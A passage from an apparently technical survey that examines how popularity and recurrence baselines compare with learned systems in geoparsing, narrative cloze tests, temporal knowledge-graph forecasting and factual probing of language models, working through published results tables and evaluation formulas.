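- Accuracy within 161 km (100 miles) is the share of answers that close to the right point. It is also 70%, because Minnesota's Clay County is much further away than that.
- Mean error is the average distance from the right point, here 258 km.
- The area under the error curve (AUC) is roughly the average error on a logarithmic scale from 0 to 1, so lower is better. Here it is 0.20.

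For errors of x kilometres on N names, the last measure is approximately

AUC = (1/N) × Σ ln(x + 1) / ln(20,039)

The largest possible error is 20,039 km, half the Earth's circumference. The logarithm stops a few huge errors from dominating the score, but it also gives small errors a lot of weight. An error of 70 km counts for 0.43, almost half as much as an error of 7,000 km.

### A tie on GeoWebNews

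Gritta, Pilehvar and Collier (2018) recommend in *A Pragmatic Guide to Geoparsing Evaluation* that every evaluation include the population heuristic, because it can beat many existing systems. They also built GeoWebNews, a dataset of 200 news articles, each from a different website, and used it to compare the heuristic with CamCoder, their own neural network. The table gives the results on 2,401 names when the systems did not have to find the names themselves.

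| | Within 161 km | Mean error | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CamCoder | 94% | 232 km | 0.06 |
| Population heuristic | 94% | 250 km | 0.07 |

CamCoder uses the words around a name and the other place names in the text. It also takes the candidates' populations as input, which makes the tie less surprising. Two older systems, the Edinburgh Geoparser and Yahoo! Placemaker, scored 91% on the names they found.

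Gritta and colleagues conclude that the names in GeoWebNews are not very ambiguous. Choosing the most populous place misses only about 144 of the 2,401 names, so a perfect system would score just six percentage points higher. The test is therefore nearly useless for showing whether a system can resolve ambiguous names. The researchers had also left out 209 names of streets, buildings and similar places, most of which the heuristic could not have found in GeoNames. As in entity linking, a tie with the baseline doesn't show that a system ignores context.

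### A contest entry that used only population

In 2019, SemEval, a series of contests in language processing, included a task on place names in biomedical articles. Eight teams submitted systems. *Are We There Yet?* (Wang and Hu, 2020) describes the three best complete systems, all of which used neural networks to find the names. To resolve them, the winner, DM_NLP, trained a classifier on clues that included the surrounding text. UniMelb also trained a classifier, with population as one of its clues. UArizona used the population heuristic, which chooses the most populous candidate.

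UArizona's success doesn't prove that context was useless, because a complete system's score also depends on how well it finds names. But the heuristic suits these articles. When Hu and colleagues later tested 18 individual methods on names from the contest, the heuristic placed 81% of the names within 161 km of their true locations. Only GENRE, one of the entity linkers from the ShadowLink tests in the previous section, did better, with 84%.

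The contest's test set had only 45 articles, all from biomedicine, so Wang and Hu rebuilt the three systems and tried them on other kinds of text. They used EUPEG, an online platform they had developed, which has eight datasets and nine existing systems for comparison. The classifiers of DM_NLP and UniMelb were trained on biomedical articles, and Wang and Hu had no large general dataset for retraining them, so they used the population heuristic to resolve names in all three systems.

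This was a reasonable compromise, but it means the comparison doesn't measure how well the contest's winners choose between places. On GeoVirus, a set of news articles about disease outbreaks, the three systems put 65.5%, 65.7% and 64.0% of names within 161 km of their true locations. Since all three used the same rule to choose, these small differences come from which names each system found.

Wang and Hu's conclusion that the problem could be considered solved for well-formatted texts about prominent places seems generous. On GeoVirus, a dataset of such texts, the Edinburgh Geoparser placed 80.7% of names within 161 km of their true locations, about 15 percentage points more than the heuristic, although the Geoparser found fewer names.

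### From news to WikToR

WikToR was built to contain ambiguous names. It consists of 5,000 Wikipedia articles about places that share their names with others, such as Santa Maria in California and Santa Maria in the Philippine province of Bulacan. Gritta and colleagues call it quite artificial, but also the hardest test of ambiguity they know of.

Hu and colleagues gave every method the same place names, which makes their results easier to compare than EUPEG's. The table shows the share of names that each method placed within 161 km of their true locations. TR-News mixes global and local news, and LGL comes from local newspapers.

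| | GeoVirus | TR-News | LGL | WikToR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population heuristic | 84% | 72% | 60% | 22% |
| CamCoder | 83% | 67% | 62% | 63% |
| SHS | 76% | 69% | 69% | 71% |
| GENRE | 92% | 84% | 82% | 81% |

The heuristic scores 62 points lower on WikToR than on GeoVirus. CamCoder does no better than the heuristic on GeoVirus but beats it by 41 points on WikToR. By the headroom formula, CamCoder must correctly resolve at least 53% of the WikToR names that the heuristic misses, and GENRE at least 76%.

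CamCoder and GENRE both learned from Wikipedia, and WikToR is made of Wikipedia articles, so some of the test texts may have been in their training data. SHS, a method by Kamalloo and Rafiei, has no training data. It looks for the smallest set of regions that covers all the places in a document. Its 71% on WikToR must therefore come from the other place names in the text, although an encyclopedia article probably contains more such clues than a news report does.

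But SHS loses accuracy on easier texts in exchange, scoring eight points below the heuristic on GeoVirus. Kamalloo and Rafiei give examples of both effects. If an article mentions Toronto, London and Kingston, a reader will suspect that all three are in Ontario, but the population heuristic chooses London in England and Kingston in Jamaica. Looking for places close together helps with articles like this. If an article mentions London, Aberdeen and Edinburgh, however, SHS places all three in Canada, where each has a namesake, when the population heuristic would probably have been right.

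LGL lies between the extremes because its newspapers cover small towns for readers who live nearby and don't need to be told the state. The heuristic does even worse on some historical texts. It scores 43% on American Civil War records and 27% on old writing about the English Lake District, compared with 77% and 69% for GENRE. Shared names are only part of the difficulty, since these texts also mention creeks and hills, which have no inhabitants.

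### What counts as right

The 161 km limit can hide a wrong choice. Zhang and Bethard quote a sentence about "Los Angeles police officers", for which the heuristic returns Los Angeles County, with 9.8 million inhabitants, instead of the city, with 4.0 million. The answer still counts as correct because the two points are less than 161 km apart.

The distance limit can also make a correct choice count as an error. The central points that GeoNames and Wikipedia give for Russia are about 730 km apart. If a dataset uses Wikipedia's coordinates, a system that correctly picks Russia in GeoNames gets no credit. The same happens with China, where the points are about 180 km apart.

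To avoid such errors, Hu and colleagues ignored 29 common names, such as "China", "American" and "Europe", which occur 3,147 times in their data. This is fair to systems that use different gazetteers, but these names are also some of the easiest to resolve, and keeping easy names in a test makes the heuristic look closer to its competitors. Suppose one system gets 90% of names right and another 80%, and a fifth of the names are countries that both get right. Without the countries, their scores are 87.5% and 75%, so the gap grows from 10 points to 12.5.

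The choice of names has a surprisingly large effect on GeoWebNews scores. All the scores below come from picking the most populous candidate in some or all of the same 200 articles.

| Study | Names tested | Within 161 km |
|---|---|---|
| Gritta and colleagues | 2,401 names, with the gazetteer's form of each name supplied | 94% |
| Hu and colleagues | Only names that the Edinburgh Geoparser recognized | 85% |
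| Zhang and Bethard | 477 names in a held-out fifth of the articles | 77% |
| Wang and Hu | Names found by Stanford's name recognizer | 70% |
| Hu and colleagues | All names except the 29 they ignored | 61% |

A system that looks up "Russian" may fail to find Russia unless it is given the name as it appears in the gazetteer. The two results from Hu and colleagues also show that names a program can recognize easily tend to be easy to resolve. This is another reason not to copy a baseline score, such as the 94%, from an older paper.

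### How much does context add?

GeoNorm, which Zhang and Bethard introduced in 2023, can run with or without context, so the benefit of context can be measured separately from other improvements. It searches GeoNames for exact matches to a name, then for looser ones, and sorts the candidates by population. A transformer, the type of neural network used in BERT, then reranks them using each candidate's name, its type of place and the logarithm of its population. To add context, GeoNorm resolves countries, states and counties first, then gives their codes to the network to help resolve the remaining names.

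| | LGL | GeoWebNews | TR-News |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most populous candidate, exact entry | 60.6% | 69.4% | 71.6% |
| Reranked without context, exact entry | 76.1% | 78.8% | 79.8% |
| Reranked with context, exact entry | 80.7% | 82.8% | 91.8% |
| Most populous candidate, within 161 km | 68.5% | 77.4% | 81.2% |
| Reranked without context, within 161 km | 78.5% | 83.4% | 81.6% |
| Reranked with context, within 161 km | 82.4% | 86.2% | 93.3% |

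On LGL, GeoNorm beats choosing the most populous candidate by 20.1 points, and 15.5 of those points come before it uses any context. Most of its advantage there comes from a better default answer, as LEXAS's did on newspaper text. For instance, the reranker learns that "Los Angeles" usually means the city, even though the county has more people.

On TR-News, reranking without context adds 8.2 points when only the exact entry counts as correct, but only 0.4 when any place within 161 km counts. Nearly all of the 8.2-point gain must come from choosing between places close to each other, such as a city and its county. Context adds about 12 points by either measure, so it helps GeoNorm choose between distant places with the same name. The TR-News test has only 282 names, though, so 12 points is about 34 names.

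GeoNorm resolves Clay County, Minnesota correctly when it has context. Even with context, it resolves a mention of "New London" to a town of 27,179 people instead of the correct one, which has 1,882. The context raised the correct town's rank only from fourth to second.

On GeoWebNews, GeoNorm's 20 candidates include the right entry for only 86.6% of names. The most populous candidate is right for 69.4% of names, which leaves 17.2% of names where a better choice among the candidates could help. GeoNorm beats this population baseline by 13.4 points, so it correctly resolves at least 78% of those remaining names. More of its errors on this dataset therefore come from failing to find the right candidate than from choosing the wrong one.

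### Population inside a language-model system

Lin, Joshi and colleagues (2025) built *RACCOON*, which uses OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini to choose among candidate places. The model first predicts the country of each place. The system then searches GeoNames, sorts the matches by population and keeps the top 20. The model receives these candidates with the article and returns coordinates. Of its answers, 86% fall within 161 km of the correct location on GeoVirus, 90% on GeoWebNews and 85% on LGL.

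Lin and colleagues also tried keeping only the most populous candidate, which is close to applying the population heuristic within the country the model guessed. This scored 81%, 86% and 80% on the three datasets, so choosing among 20 candidates adds only about five points on each.

In another test, removing the sorting by population improved RACCOON's results on LGL. With Google's Gemini as the language model, the area under the error curve on LGL also improved, from 0.161 to 0.134. On GeoVirus, however, removing the sorting lowered the Gemini version's accuracy within 161 km from 85.9% to 84.0%. Sorting by population seems to help with news about well-known places and hurt with local news. One reason is that a small place with a common word like "North" in its name may not make the top 20, so it is never passed to the model.

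Lin and colleagues acknowledge that RACCOON seems to have a population bias. They plotted its accuracy against the population of the correct place and found that it was lower for small places. Accuracy also dropped for the largest places, probably because gazetteers disagree about the central points of large areas. The test without sorting is better evidence of bias than the plot, since small places could be harder for other reasons.

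The language model without a gazetteer scored 90% on LGL, but only on the 2,964 of 4,463 names for which it returned usable answers. Counting the missing answers as errors lowers its score to about 60%, compared with 84% for RACCOON.

Few of these papers break down their results in a way that shows which systems can resolve ambiguous names. Lin and colleagues report accuracy by population, while Hu and colleagues and Zhang and Bethard report it by type of place. Wang and Hu compare datasets of different difficulty. The breakdown by population comes closest, but population isn't the same as ambiguity, as ShadowLink's obscure entities with unique names showed. Scoring dominant and minority cases separately would directly test whether a system can resolve ambiguity, and anyone with a gazetteer and the system's answers could do it.

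## Do models that predict events and facts outdo simple counts of the past?

Models that predict events and facts often beat simple counts of the past by only a little, and sometimes they do worse. On two of five common datasets for forecasting facts, a rule that mostly repeats past facts beat every published model in the comparison. In these tasks, a system has to work out which event is missing from a story or which fact will hold next, rather than choose between namesakes as in entity linking or identifying place names. The baseline answers from counts of earlier events.

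### The missing event in a story

Since 2008, researchers have used the narrative cloze test to measure what systems have learned about event sequences. A program follows one person through a news article and lists the events involving that person. From "Mary emailed Jim and he responded to her immediately", it extracts two events for Mary, who is the subject of "email" and the object of "respond". The test hides one event in the list, and a system ranks all the events in its vocabulary by how well they fill the gap. A system that has learned scripts, meaning the usual course of events in situations such as an arrest or a restaurant meal, should rank the hidden event near the top.

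The popularity baseline for this test ranks events by how often they occur in the training articles, so it produces the same list for every gap. Pichotta and Mooney introduced it in *Statistical Script Learning with Multi-Argument Events* (2014), six years after the test. They trained their models on about 1.1 million New York Times articles and hid 10,000 events. The table shows how often the hidden event was among the first ten guesses. In the harder version of the test, the system also has to work out how the event's other participants are involved.

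| | One participant | All participants |
|---|---|---|
| Random events | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Most frequent events | 29.7% | 21.6% |
| Earlier script model | 28.2% | 20.9% |
| Pichotta and Mooney's model | 33.6% | 24.5% |

The earlier script model did slightly worse than the baseline, even though only the script model used the rest of the chain. Pichotta and Mooney's model beat the baseline by 3.9 and 2.9 points, and both gains were statistically significant.

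The baseline always makes the same ten guesses, so its 29.7% is also the share of hidden events that are among the ten most common, which are the dominant cases here. By the headroom formula, Pichotta and Mooney's model must have found at least 5.5% of the less common events. It may have found many more, but the totals aren't enough to tell.

*Script Induction as Language Modeling* (Rudinger, Rastogi and colleagues, 2015) tested a popularity baseline on 17,836 gaps, with 12,452 possible events. The baseline had the hidden event in its first ten guesses 29.5% of the time, compared with 11.6% for the method that the test's inventors had used in 2008. That method relies on pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares how often two events occur in the same chain with how often they would if they were unrelated. Because PMI divides by each event's own frequency, it removes most of the advantage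 of common events. For "eat", it finds sensible partners such as "taste", "cook" and "overeat", but the hidden event is usually something more common.

Rudinger and colleagues also trained a small language model to predict each event from the few before it, and the model scored 36.6%. They concluded that either language models are a better way to learn scripts or the test is a poor measure of script knowledge.

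Their results for chains of different lengths favour the second explanation. The baseline's score rises from 23.9% on chains of two events to 37.9% on chains of nine. Since the baseline does not use the chain, its score can only rise because hidden events in longer chains tend to be more common. The language model's score rises too, from 34.1% to 43.2%, but its lead over the baseline falls from about ten points to five. If the test mainly measured understanding of the story, a longer story should have increased the lead. Rudinger and colleagues think the extra context probably did help, because a version of the model that reached back four events did slightly better on long chains than one that reached back two.

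### How the test came to reward common events

*Behind the Scenes of an Evolving Event Cloze Test* (Chambers, 2017) argues that the test had changed without researchers noticing the consequences. In the original version, which Chambers invented with Dan Jurafsky, people read selected documents and wrote down the events of one central chain. They listed each event only once and left out the verb "be".

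From 2012, researchers generated the tests automatically. They used every chain in a document, including any mistakes by the extraction software, and told the system where in the text the missing event belonged. They also kept repeated events. One chain was "criticized, said, distributed, asking, said, said, said, said, admitted, asked". Always guessing "said" is right for five of these ten events, or 50%. If each event counts only once, as in the original test, the same guess is right for one of six, or 17%. Counting repeats matters because variants of "said" make up 20% of the data.

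Chambers rebuilt the main models and tested them on 1,000 chains to find out whether common events explained the conflicting results in earlier papers. The scores measure how often the hidden event was among a model's first 50 guesses.

| | One participant | All participants |
|---|---|---|
| Most frequent events | 33.8% | 32.2% |
| PMI | 3.8% | 6.8% |
| PMI without rare events | 39.1% | 36.4% |
| Bigrams | 46.5% | 40.8% |

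PMI is known to favour rare events. When Chambers stopped it from guessing events below a minimum frequency, its score rose from 3.8% to 39.1%, above the baseline. So the low scores that had led papers to dismiss the method mostly reflected this bias.

In one example, the chain is about somebody who scored, set up, headed and challenged, apparently in a football match. The baseline predicts "said", "had" and "told", while PMI predicts "beat", "played", "missed" and "hit". PMI's predictions seem to reflect more knowledge of football, even if "said" is more often correct.

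Chambers concludes that language models capture frequent patterns and not script knowledge, which goes a little further than the results support. The bigram model scores a candidate by how often it comes before or after the other events in the chain. It beats the baseline by 12.7 points on the single-participant test, so it must be using the chain somehow. Chambers also reports no scores on a new hand-made test, which would have shown whether the ranking of the models changes once common events lose their advantage.

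### Two ways to repair the test

Chambers recommends having people choose the events again. They would keep those central to the situation, drop reporting verbs such as "said", and remove errors made by the extraction software. This is expensive, but Chambers sees a promising alternative in the Story Cloze, a large collection of short stories that people wrote for this purpose.

In *What Happens Next?*, Granroth-Wilding and Clark (2016) had already introduced an easier repair. They turned the test into a multiple-choice question whose options are the real next event and four events from elsewhere in the corpus. They also removed the ten most frequent events from the test chains, because "have" alone accounted for 3.5% of the training events.

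Multiple choice removes most of the advantage of guessing common events. If the wrong options are a random sample of the corpus, common events appear among them as often as among the right answers. Choosing the most common option should then be right about 20% of the time, the same as guessing at random. Granroth-Wilding and Clark don't report this baseline, so it would be worth checking.

In Granroth-Wilding and Clark's results, PMI scores 30.5% and a bigram model 29.7%, a difference too small to be significant. In Rudinger and colleagues' open-ended test, the bigram model found the hidden event more than twice as often as PMI. The two tests differ in other ways, but the lack of a gap here fits Chambers's argument well. Granroth-Wilding and Clark's neural network, which represents each event by its verb and all its participants, scores 49.6%. Since frequency helps little with these questions,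 the network's 30-point lead over guessing is better evidence of knowledge about events than any of the scores on the open-ended test.

### A baseline for forecasting facts

A knowledge graph stores facts as a subject, a relation and an object, such as "Marta, plays for, Los Angeles Sol". A temporal knowledge graph adds a time to each fact. Forecasting means answering questions about a later time, such as which club Marta will play for next year. To do this, a model ranks every entity in the graph as a possible answer.

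Gastinger, Meilicke and colleagues (2024) observed in *History Repeats Itself* that papers on this task rarely included a simple baseline, and they designed one. Its simplest version, strict recurrence, scores a fact 1 if it has held before and 0 otherwise. For example, Marta played for four clubs between 2001 and 2009, so all four tie for 2010. The rule can break the tie by favouring her most recent club, Los Angeles Sol.

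The latest answer is a good guess for a footballer's club but a poor one for the winner of a league. Gastinger and colleagues list the winners of the Bundesliga, Germany's top football league, from 2001 to 2009:

| Club | Years won | Share of wins | Share weighted by recency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayern Munich | 2001, 2003, 2005, 2006, 2008 | 0.5 | 0.51 |
| Wolfsburg | 2009 | 0.1 | 0.20 |
| Stuttgart | 2007 | 0.1 | 0.16 |
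| Bremen | 2004 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| Dortmund | 2002 | 0.1 | 0.04 |

The nine seasons are time steps 1 to 9, and the question is about step 10. The first score divides the number of wins by 10, so Bayern gets 5/10 = 0.5. The paper gives 0.6, perhaps from dividing by nine and rounding up, but the ranking is the same either way.

The second score gives later wins more weight. A win at step k has weight k/10, so Bayern's five wins add up to 0.1 + 0.3 + 0.5 + 0.6 + 0.8 = 2.3. Dividing by 4.5, the sum of the weights for all nine years, gives 0.51. Wolfsburg's single recent win gives 0.9/4.5 = 0.20.

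The version that Gastinger and colleagues use in their experiments has an adjustable rate of decay, λ. For a question about time t, it gives step k this weight:

weight(k) = 2^(λ(k − t))

A fact's score is the total weight of the steps at which it held, divided by the total weight of all past steps. With λ = 0, every step has the same weight, so the rule counts how often the fact held. With λ = 1, each step outweighs all the earlier ones combined, so only the latest occurrence matters. In the Bundesliga example, the rule predicts Bayern for low λ and switches to Wolfsburg at about 0.75.

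Strict recurrence can't help with somebody who has no history, such as a young player joining a first club. For these cases, the relaxed version ignores the subject and uses the popularity of each object for the relation:

relaxed score = count(any subject, relation, object) / count(any subject, relation, any object)

This is the popularity baseline that groups questions by relation. In the Marta data, Umeå IK accounts for four of the nine "plays for" facts, so the baseline would predict it for any new player.

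The combined rule is a weighted average of the two:

combined score = α × (strict score with decay) + (1 − α) × (relaxed score)

Gastinger and colleagues chose λ and α separately for each relation, using validation data from before the test period. The rule needs no other training, but GDELT, one of the datasets, has 240 relations, so the rule gets much more tuning than a plain frequency count.

### The results

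The usual measure for this task is the mean reciprocal rank (MRR). A system's score on each question is 1 divided by the rank it gives the correct answer, and the MRR is the average of these scores. If the correct answers to three questions rank first, second and tenth, the MRR is (1 + 1/2 + 1/10)/3 = 0.53, or 53 in papers that multiply by 100.

Gastinger and colleagues compared their rules with 11 published methods on five datasets. GDELT, ICEWS14 and ICEWS18 contain political events from the news, such as one leader consulting another. YAGO and WIKI contain facts recorded by year, such as who plays for which club.

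| | GDELT | YAGO | WIKI | ICEWS14 | ICEWS18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best published method | 21.7 | 89.2 | 82.3 | 47.4 | 33.7 |
| Relaxed popularity | 14.2 | 5.2 | 14.3 | 14.4 | 11.6 |
| Strict recurrence with decay | 23.7 | 90.7 | 81.6 | 36.3 | 27.8 |
| Combined rule | 24.5 | 90.9 | 81.5 | 37.2 | 28.7 |

The combined rule beats every published method on GDELT and YAGO, and comes third on WIKI. On the two ICEWS datasets it beats only two of the methods and is well behind the best. On ICEWS14 it trails the top method by 10.2 points, but that method's code had not been released. It trails TiRGN, a neural model whose code Gastinger and colleagues did check, by 6.8 points.

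Popular answers contribute very little to these results. Relaxed popularity alone scores between 5.2 and 14.4, and adding it to strict recurrence never gains more than 0.9 points. The rule is strong because the same facts about the same subjects recur. This shortcut differs from those in earlier sections because it depends on the subject of the question. On YAGO and WIKI, the best settings favour the most recent answer rather than the most frequent one.

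Relaxed popularity helps with facts that can't repeat. On YAGO's questions about where someone died, strict recurrence has an MRR of 0.7 and relaxed popularity has 17.5. A person dies only once, so the best either rule can do is guess a place where many people have died.

### Repeated facts and new ones

Gastinger and colleagues also measured how often the test facts had occurred before.

| | GDELT | YAGO | WIKI | ICEWS14 | ICEWS18 |
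|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occurred at any earlier time | 64.9% | 92.7% | 87.0% | 52.4% | 50.4% |
| Occurred at the previous time step | 2.2% | 92.7% | 85.6% | 10.5% | 10.8% |

On YAGO, nearly 93% of the correct answers were also correct the year before. Much of this repetition comes from how researchers built the dataset. As Lee, Ahrabian and colleagues (2023) explain in *Temporal Knowledge Graph Forecasting Without Knowledge Using In-Context Learning*, the builders of YAGO and WIKI converted facts with a duration into facts with a time stamp. A player who stays at a club for five years can therefore appear as five separate facts, and a model can predict the last four by copying the previous year's answer.

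GDELT's facts are harder to predict by copying earlier ones. Its time steps are 15 minutes long, and 2.2% of its facts also held at the previous step. About 65% had occurred at some earlier time, but the same subject and relation may have had many different objects, so the rule often ranks the right one low. The rule's score on GDELT ranges from 12.1 to 23.7 depending on λ, which sets the balance between frequency and recency.

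The share of repeated facts can also show whether a model predicts anything new. Strict recurrence can't identify a fact that has never occurred, so new facts are the minority cases of this task. TiRGN ranks the correct answer in its top ten for 63.8% of the ICEWS14 questions, but only 52.4% of the facts had occurred before. Even if it did so for every repeated fact, it must also have done so for at least 24% of the new ones. For L2TKG, the top method on ICEWS14, the same calculation gives at least 39%. Both models have therefore learned to do more than repeat past facts.

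On YAGO, the calculation gives a lower limit close to zero, because the best published method has the answer in its top ten for 92.9% of questions and 92.7% of the facts are repeats. On GDELT, it gives no lower limit. Separate scores for repeated and new facts would be more informative than these bounds, and would show whether learned models do better on new facts in GDELT despite the combined rule's overall lead.

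### What the learned models got wrong

Gastinger and colleagues counted the most avoidable errors that four of the models made on YAGO. In these errors, the correct fact had held the year before, but the model gave an answer that had never occurred with that subject and relation. Timetraveler made 34 such errors, xERTE made 149, CEN made 286 and RE-GCN made 525.

Some of the answers were absurd. Timetraveler predicted that the Baseball Ground, a stadium, would play for Derby County. In 147 of its 149 errors, xERTE repeated the entity in the question as the answer, which is like answering that John is married to John. CEN and RE-GCN gave the right kind of answer, a player or a club, but chose the wrong one.

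These errors explain only a small part of the gap. YAGO's 20,026 test facts produce about 40,000 questions, since each fact can have its subject or its object missing. RE-GCN's 525 errors are 1.3% of these, so they can account for at most 1.3 of the 8.7 MRR points by which it trails the combined rule. The rest must come from less obvious mistakes, such as choosing one of a player's former clubs.

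The breakdown by relation is more useful because it shows that most of the difference between the models and the rule comes from questions about which club someone plays for and who is affiliated with an organization. These questions make up almost half of the test. Gastinger and colleagues suggest keeping YAGO as a sanity check, because a good forecasting model should at least learn to repeat a stable fact. On ICEWS14, they found that even models with better overall scores did worse than the rule on some relations, such as visits and arrests.

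### Language models given a list of past facts

Lee and colleagues tested whether a general language model could forecast without training for the task. They gave GPT-NeoX, an open model with 20 billion parameters, a list of up to 100 past facts about the subject and asked it to complete the next one. They compared it with two rules applied to the same kind of list, one choosing the most frequent answer and the other the most recent. The table shows how often each method's first guess was right. The GPT-NeoX results use the better of two ways to select the facts.

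| | ICEWS14 | ICEWS18 | WIKI | YAGO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most frequent answer | 24.3% | 14.1% | 54.9% | 76.6% |
| Most recent answer | 22.8% | 12.0% | 70.1% | 88.6% |
| GPT-NeoX | 32.4% | 19.6% | 72.1% | 78.7% |
| Best model trained for the task | 33.2% | 22.3% | 78.6% | 84.5% |

On ICEWS14, GPT-NeoX beats the frequency rule by eight points and nearly matches the best trained model, so it must be combining clues in the list in a way that neither rule does. Its advantage is mostly in the first guess, though. The right answer is in its top ten 56.5% of the time, compared with 53.6% for the recency rule.

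On YAGO, choosing the most recent answer beats GPT-NeoX by almost ten points and beats every trained model in the table. Lee and colleagues write in their introduction that the language model outperforms the better rule on each dataset, but the YAGO scores in their appendix contradict this. Their main text compares the model with the rules only on the ICEWS datasets. They explain that each fact there is a distinct event. That is a good reason to prefer ICEWS for this test, but the YAGO result still matters because it shows a language model failing to copy an answer that was in its input.

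A language model may also have memorised the events of 2014 in training, or be biased towards countries that appear often in its training data. To test this, Lee and colleagues replaced all the names with numbers. This made almost no difference to GPT-J, a smaller open model, whose top prediction on ICEWS14 was right 29.3% of the time with numbers and 28.5% with names. So these models seem to find the answer from patterns in the list itself rather than from memorised news or the fame of the entities.

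The order of the list also matters. GPT-NeoX did worse when Lee and colleagues removed the dates, and even worse when they shuffled the facts. Shuffling can't affect a rule that only counts, so the drop it caused is further evidence that the model does more than count.

OpenAI's GPT-3.5, by contrast, made some use of the names, since it scored 18.6% on ICEWS14 with names and 16.2% with numbers. But both scores are below the 24.3% from choosing the most frequent past answer.

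Unlike the graph models, GPT-NeoX can only choose an answer that appears in its list. Its lead over the counting rules therefore shows that it chooses better among entities the subject has already dealt with, not that it can predict a completely new one.

### Training and the choice of wrong answers

Later work trained language models for the task. In *GenTKG*, Liao, Jia and colleagues (2023) first retrieve past facts with the same subject and relation, then add facts whose relations tend to come before the one being predicted. For example, a phone call between two leaders may precede a formal consultation. They fine-tuned Llama 2, an open model from Meta, on only 1,024 examples and report that it outperformed earlier methods. The retrieval step starts with the same facts that strict recurrence uses, so the recurrence rule is a natural baseline for this kind of system.

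In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Large Language Models on Temporal Event Forecasting*, Chang, Ye and colleagues (2024) built a dataset of 12,542 events from news about the Middle East and tested language models on the 1,766 events from its final year. The models chose each event's missing entity from six options. In the main test, the five wrong options came from recent events in the same story or from the subject's past. Another test drew them at random from the whole dataset.

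| | Wrong options from related events | Random wrong options |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, untrained | 35.3% | 64.3% |
| LoGo, a trained graph model | 39.7% | 57.0% |

Changing how the wrong options are chosen reverses the ranking. Chang, Ye and colleagues suggest that the language model is better at easy questions that need only general knowledge. Repetition may also contribute. With random options, the right answer will often be the only one that has appeared in the story, so a rule that picks familiar entities could do well. That rule loses most of its advantage when the wrong options have also appeared recently. Running a frequency rule and a recency rule on both sets of options would show how much of the 29-point difference comes from repetition.

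Fine-tuning helped most. Vicuna, a small open model, rose from 20.3% to 52.7% when it received past events, and reached 58.0% with news summaries as well. But Chang, Ye and colleagues report that language models still favour popular entities and do badly on the long tail, particularly when they retrieve past events to answer. The labels are also imperfect. People judged 72.6% of a sample of 78 extracted events to be valid, so small differences between systems on this dataset don't mean much.

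### Adjusting scores for popularity

Researchers also use knowledge graphs without dates, where the task is to fill in missing facts. Gastinger and colleagues cite earlier work in which simple rules outperformed learned models on this task too. In 2020, Mohamed and colleagues proposed a popularity-adjusted evaluation for the task.

One way to make such an adjustment is to give a test item less weight if its answer is common:

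adjusted MRR = Σ (weight × 1/rank) / Σ weight, where weight = 1 / count^β

The exponent β controls the strength of the adjustment. With β = 0, every item counts equally, which gives the ordinary MRR. With β = 1 and counts taken from the test itself, every answer has the same total weight, as in the average over entities described earlier.

Suppose a test has 100 questions about nationality. The answer to 90 of them is the United States, and the answer to each of the other ten is a different small country. A model ranks the correct answer first when it is the United States and tenth when it is a small country. Its ordinary MRR is 0.91. With β = 0.5 the score falls to 0.54, and with β = 1 it falls to 0.18. The score of a model that had learned to recognize people from the small countries would fall much less.

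The adjusted score depends heavily on β, so researchers should choose β before seeing the results or report scores for several values. A high β also makes the score noisy, because a few items with rare answers then get most of the weight. In the example, ten of the 100 questions get ten-elevenths of the weight.

However, adjusting for popularity wouldn't reveal the shortcut in YAGO. If a player spends ten years at an obscure club, that club is a rare answer, but strict recurrence still gets it right nearly every year. Giving rare answers more weight could even raise strict recurrence's score. For forecasting, researchers need to separate new facts from repeated ones, whether or not the answers are popular.

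## Do language models' answers go beyond popular answers?

Language models can answer questions that a popularity baseline always gets wrong, so they do more than repeat popular answers. It is harder to tell how strongly popularity still influences their answers, because a model that guessed at random would produce much the same results as some of the most striking published figures.

Researchers use popularity in two ways when they test a model that answers from memory. They can compare the model with a baseline that always gives the most popular answer, such as the most common birthplace for every person. They can also sort the questions by how well known their subjects are and compare the model's accuracy on famous and obscure ones, but this doesn't provide a baseline. A model that scores 70% on famous people and 10% on obscure ones may never have given a popular answer in place of a correct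 one. Its training data may contain more about the famous people.

### Filling in the blank

In 2019, Petroni and colleagues published LAMA, a test that turns facts from a knowledge base into sentences with a missing word, such as "Paris is the capital of ___". A model gets a point if it supplies the same word as the knowledge base. Good scores suggested that people could retrieve facts from a language model just by asking for them.

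A 2022 study of causal effects by Elazar and colleagues describes some of the doubts that followed. Some names make the answer easy to guess, as when a model answers that Enrico Fermi was born in Italy because his name sounds Italian. In 2021, Cao and colleagues examined how much the results depend on the wording of the prompt and the type of answer it calls for.

The popularity baseline for this test groups the questions by relation, so it would name the same television network for every show. A high score for this rule would mean that the answers are easy to guess, but not that a particular model is guessing. Elazar and colleagues tried to measure the guessing itself, by looking for three shortcuts:

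- Repetition: the model repeats a sentence from its training text.
- Wording: the model gives the answer that appears most often with the wording of the prompt, whatever the subject. This is close to the popularity baseline.
- Companion: the model gives the answer that shares the most sentences with the subject, whatever the question. For "Barack Obama was born in ___", that would be Chicago.

Changing the counts in the training text and retraining the model would show directly whether its answers change, but this is too expensive to do routinely, so Elazar and colleagues estimated the effects from existing models and counts. To test the companion shortcut, they recorded whether the model answered with the subject's most frequent companion or the runner-up, and averaged the difference over many subjects and prompts. For example, Safari, the web browser, appears with Apple in 269 sentences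 and with Google in 256.

Leaders also have higher counts than runners-up, so the researchers grouped the pairs into five bands by the number of shared sentences and adjusted for the band:

P(model gives the answer | do(leader)) = Σ over bands c of P(model gives the answer | leader, c) × P(c)

The "do" marks this probability as an estimate of what would happen if somebody made this answer the leader. The effect is the difference, in percentage points, between this probability and the same probability for a runner-up.

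A model may answer "Apple" when asked who makes Safari because it has learned that fact, or only because the two names often appear together. To distinguish these cases, Elazar and colleagues wrote 194 extra prompts that call for the same type of answer but ask something else, such as "Safari was sold to ___". A model that still gives the name most often paired with the subject is probably not using the rest of the prompt.

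They tested 32 models of the BERT type. The table shows some of the results, along with two artificial models as controls.

| | Repetition | Wording | Companion |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 3.0 | 12.4 | 18.5 |
| BERT-large | 4.1 | 9.3 | 19.8 |
| ALBERT-xxlarge | 4.9 | 6.5 | 16.5 |
| RoBERTa-base, retrained | 5.4 | 16.6 | 5.8 |
| A model that always uses the shortcut | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| A model that is always right | 1.6 | 0 | 0.2 |

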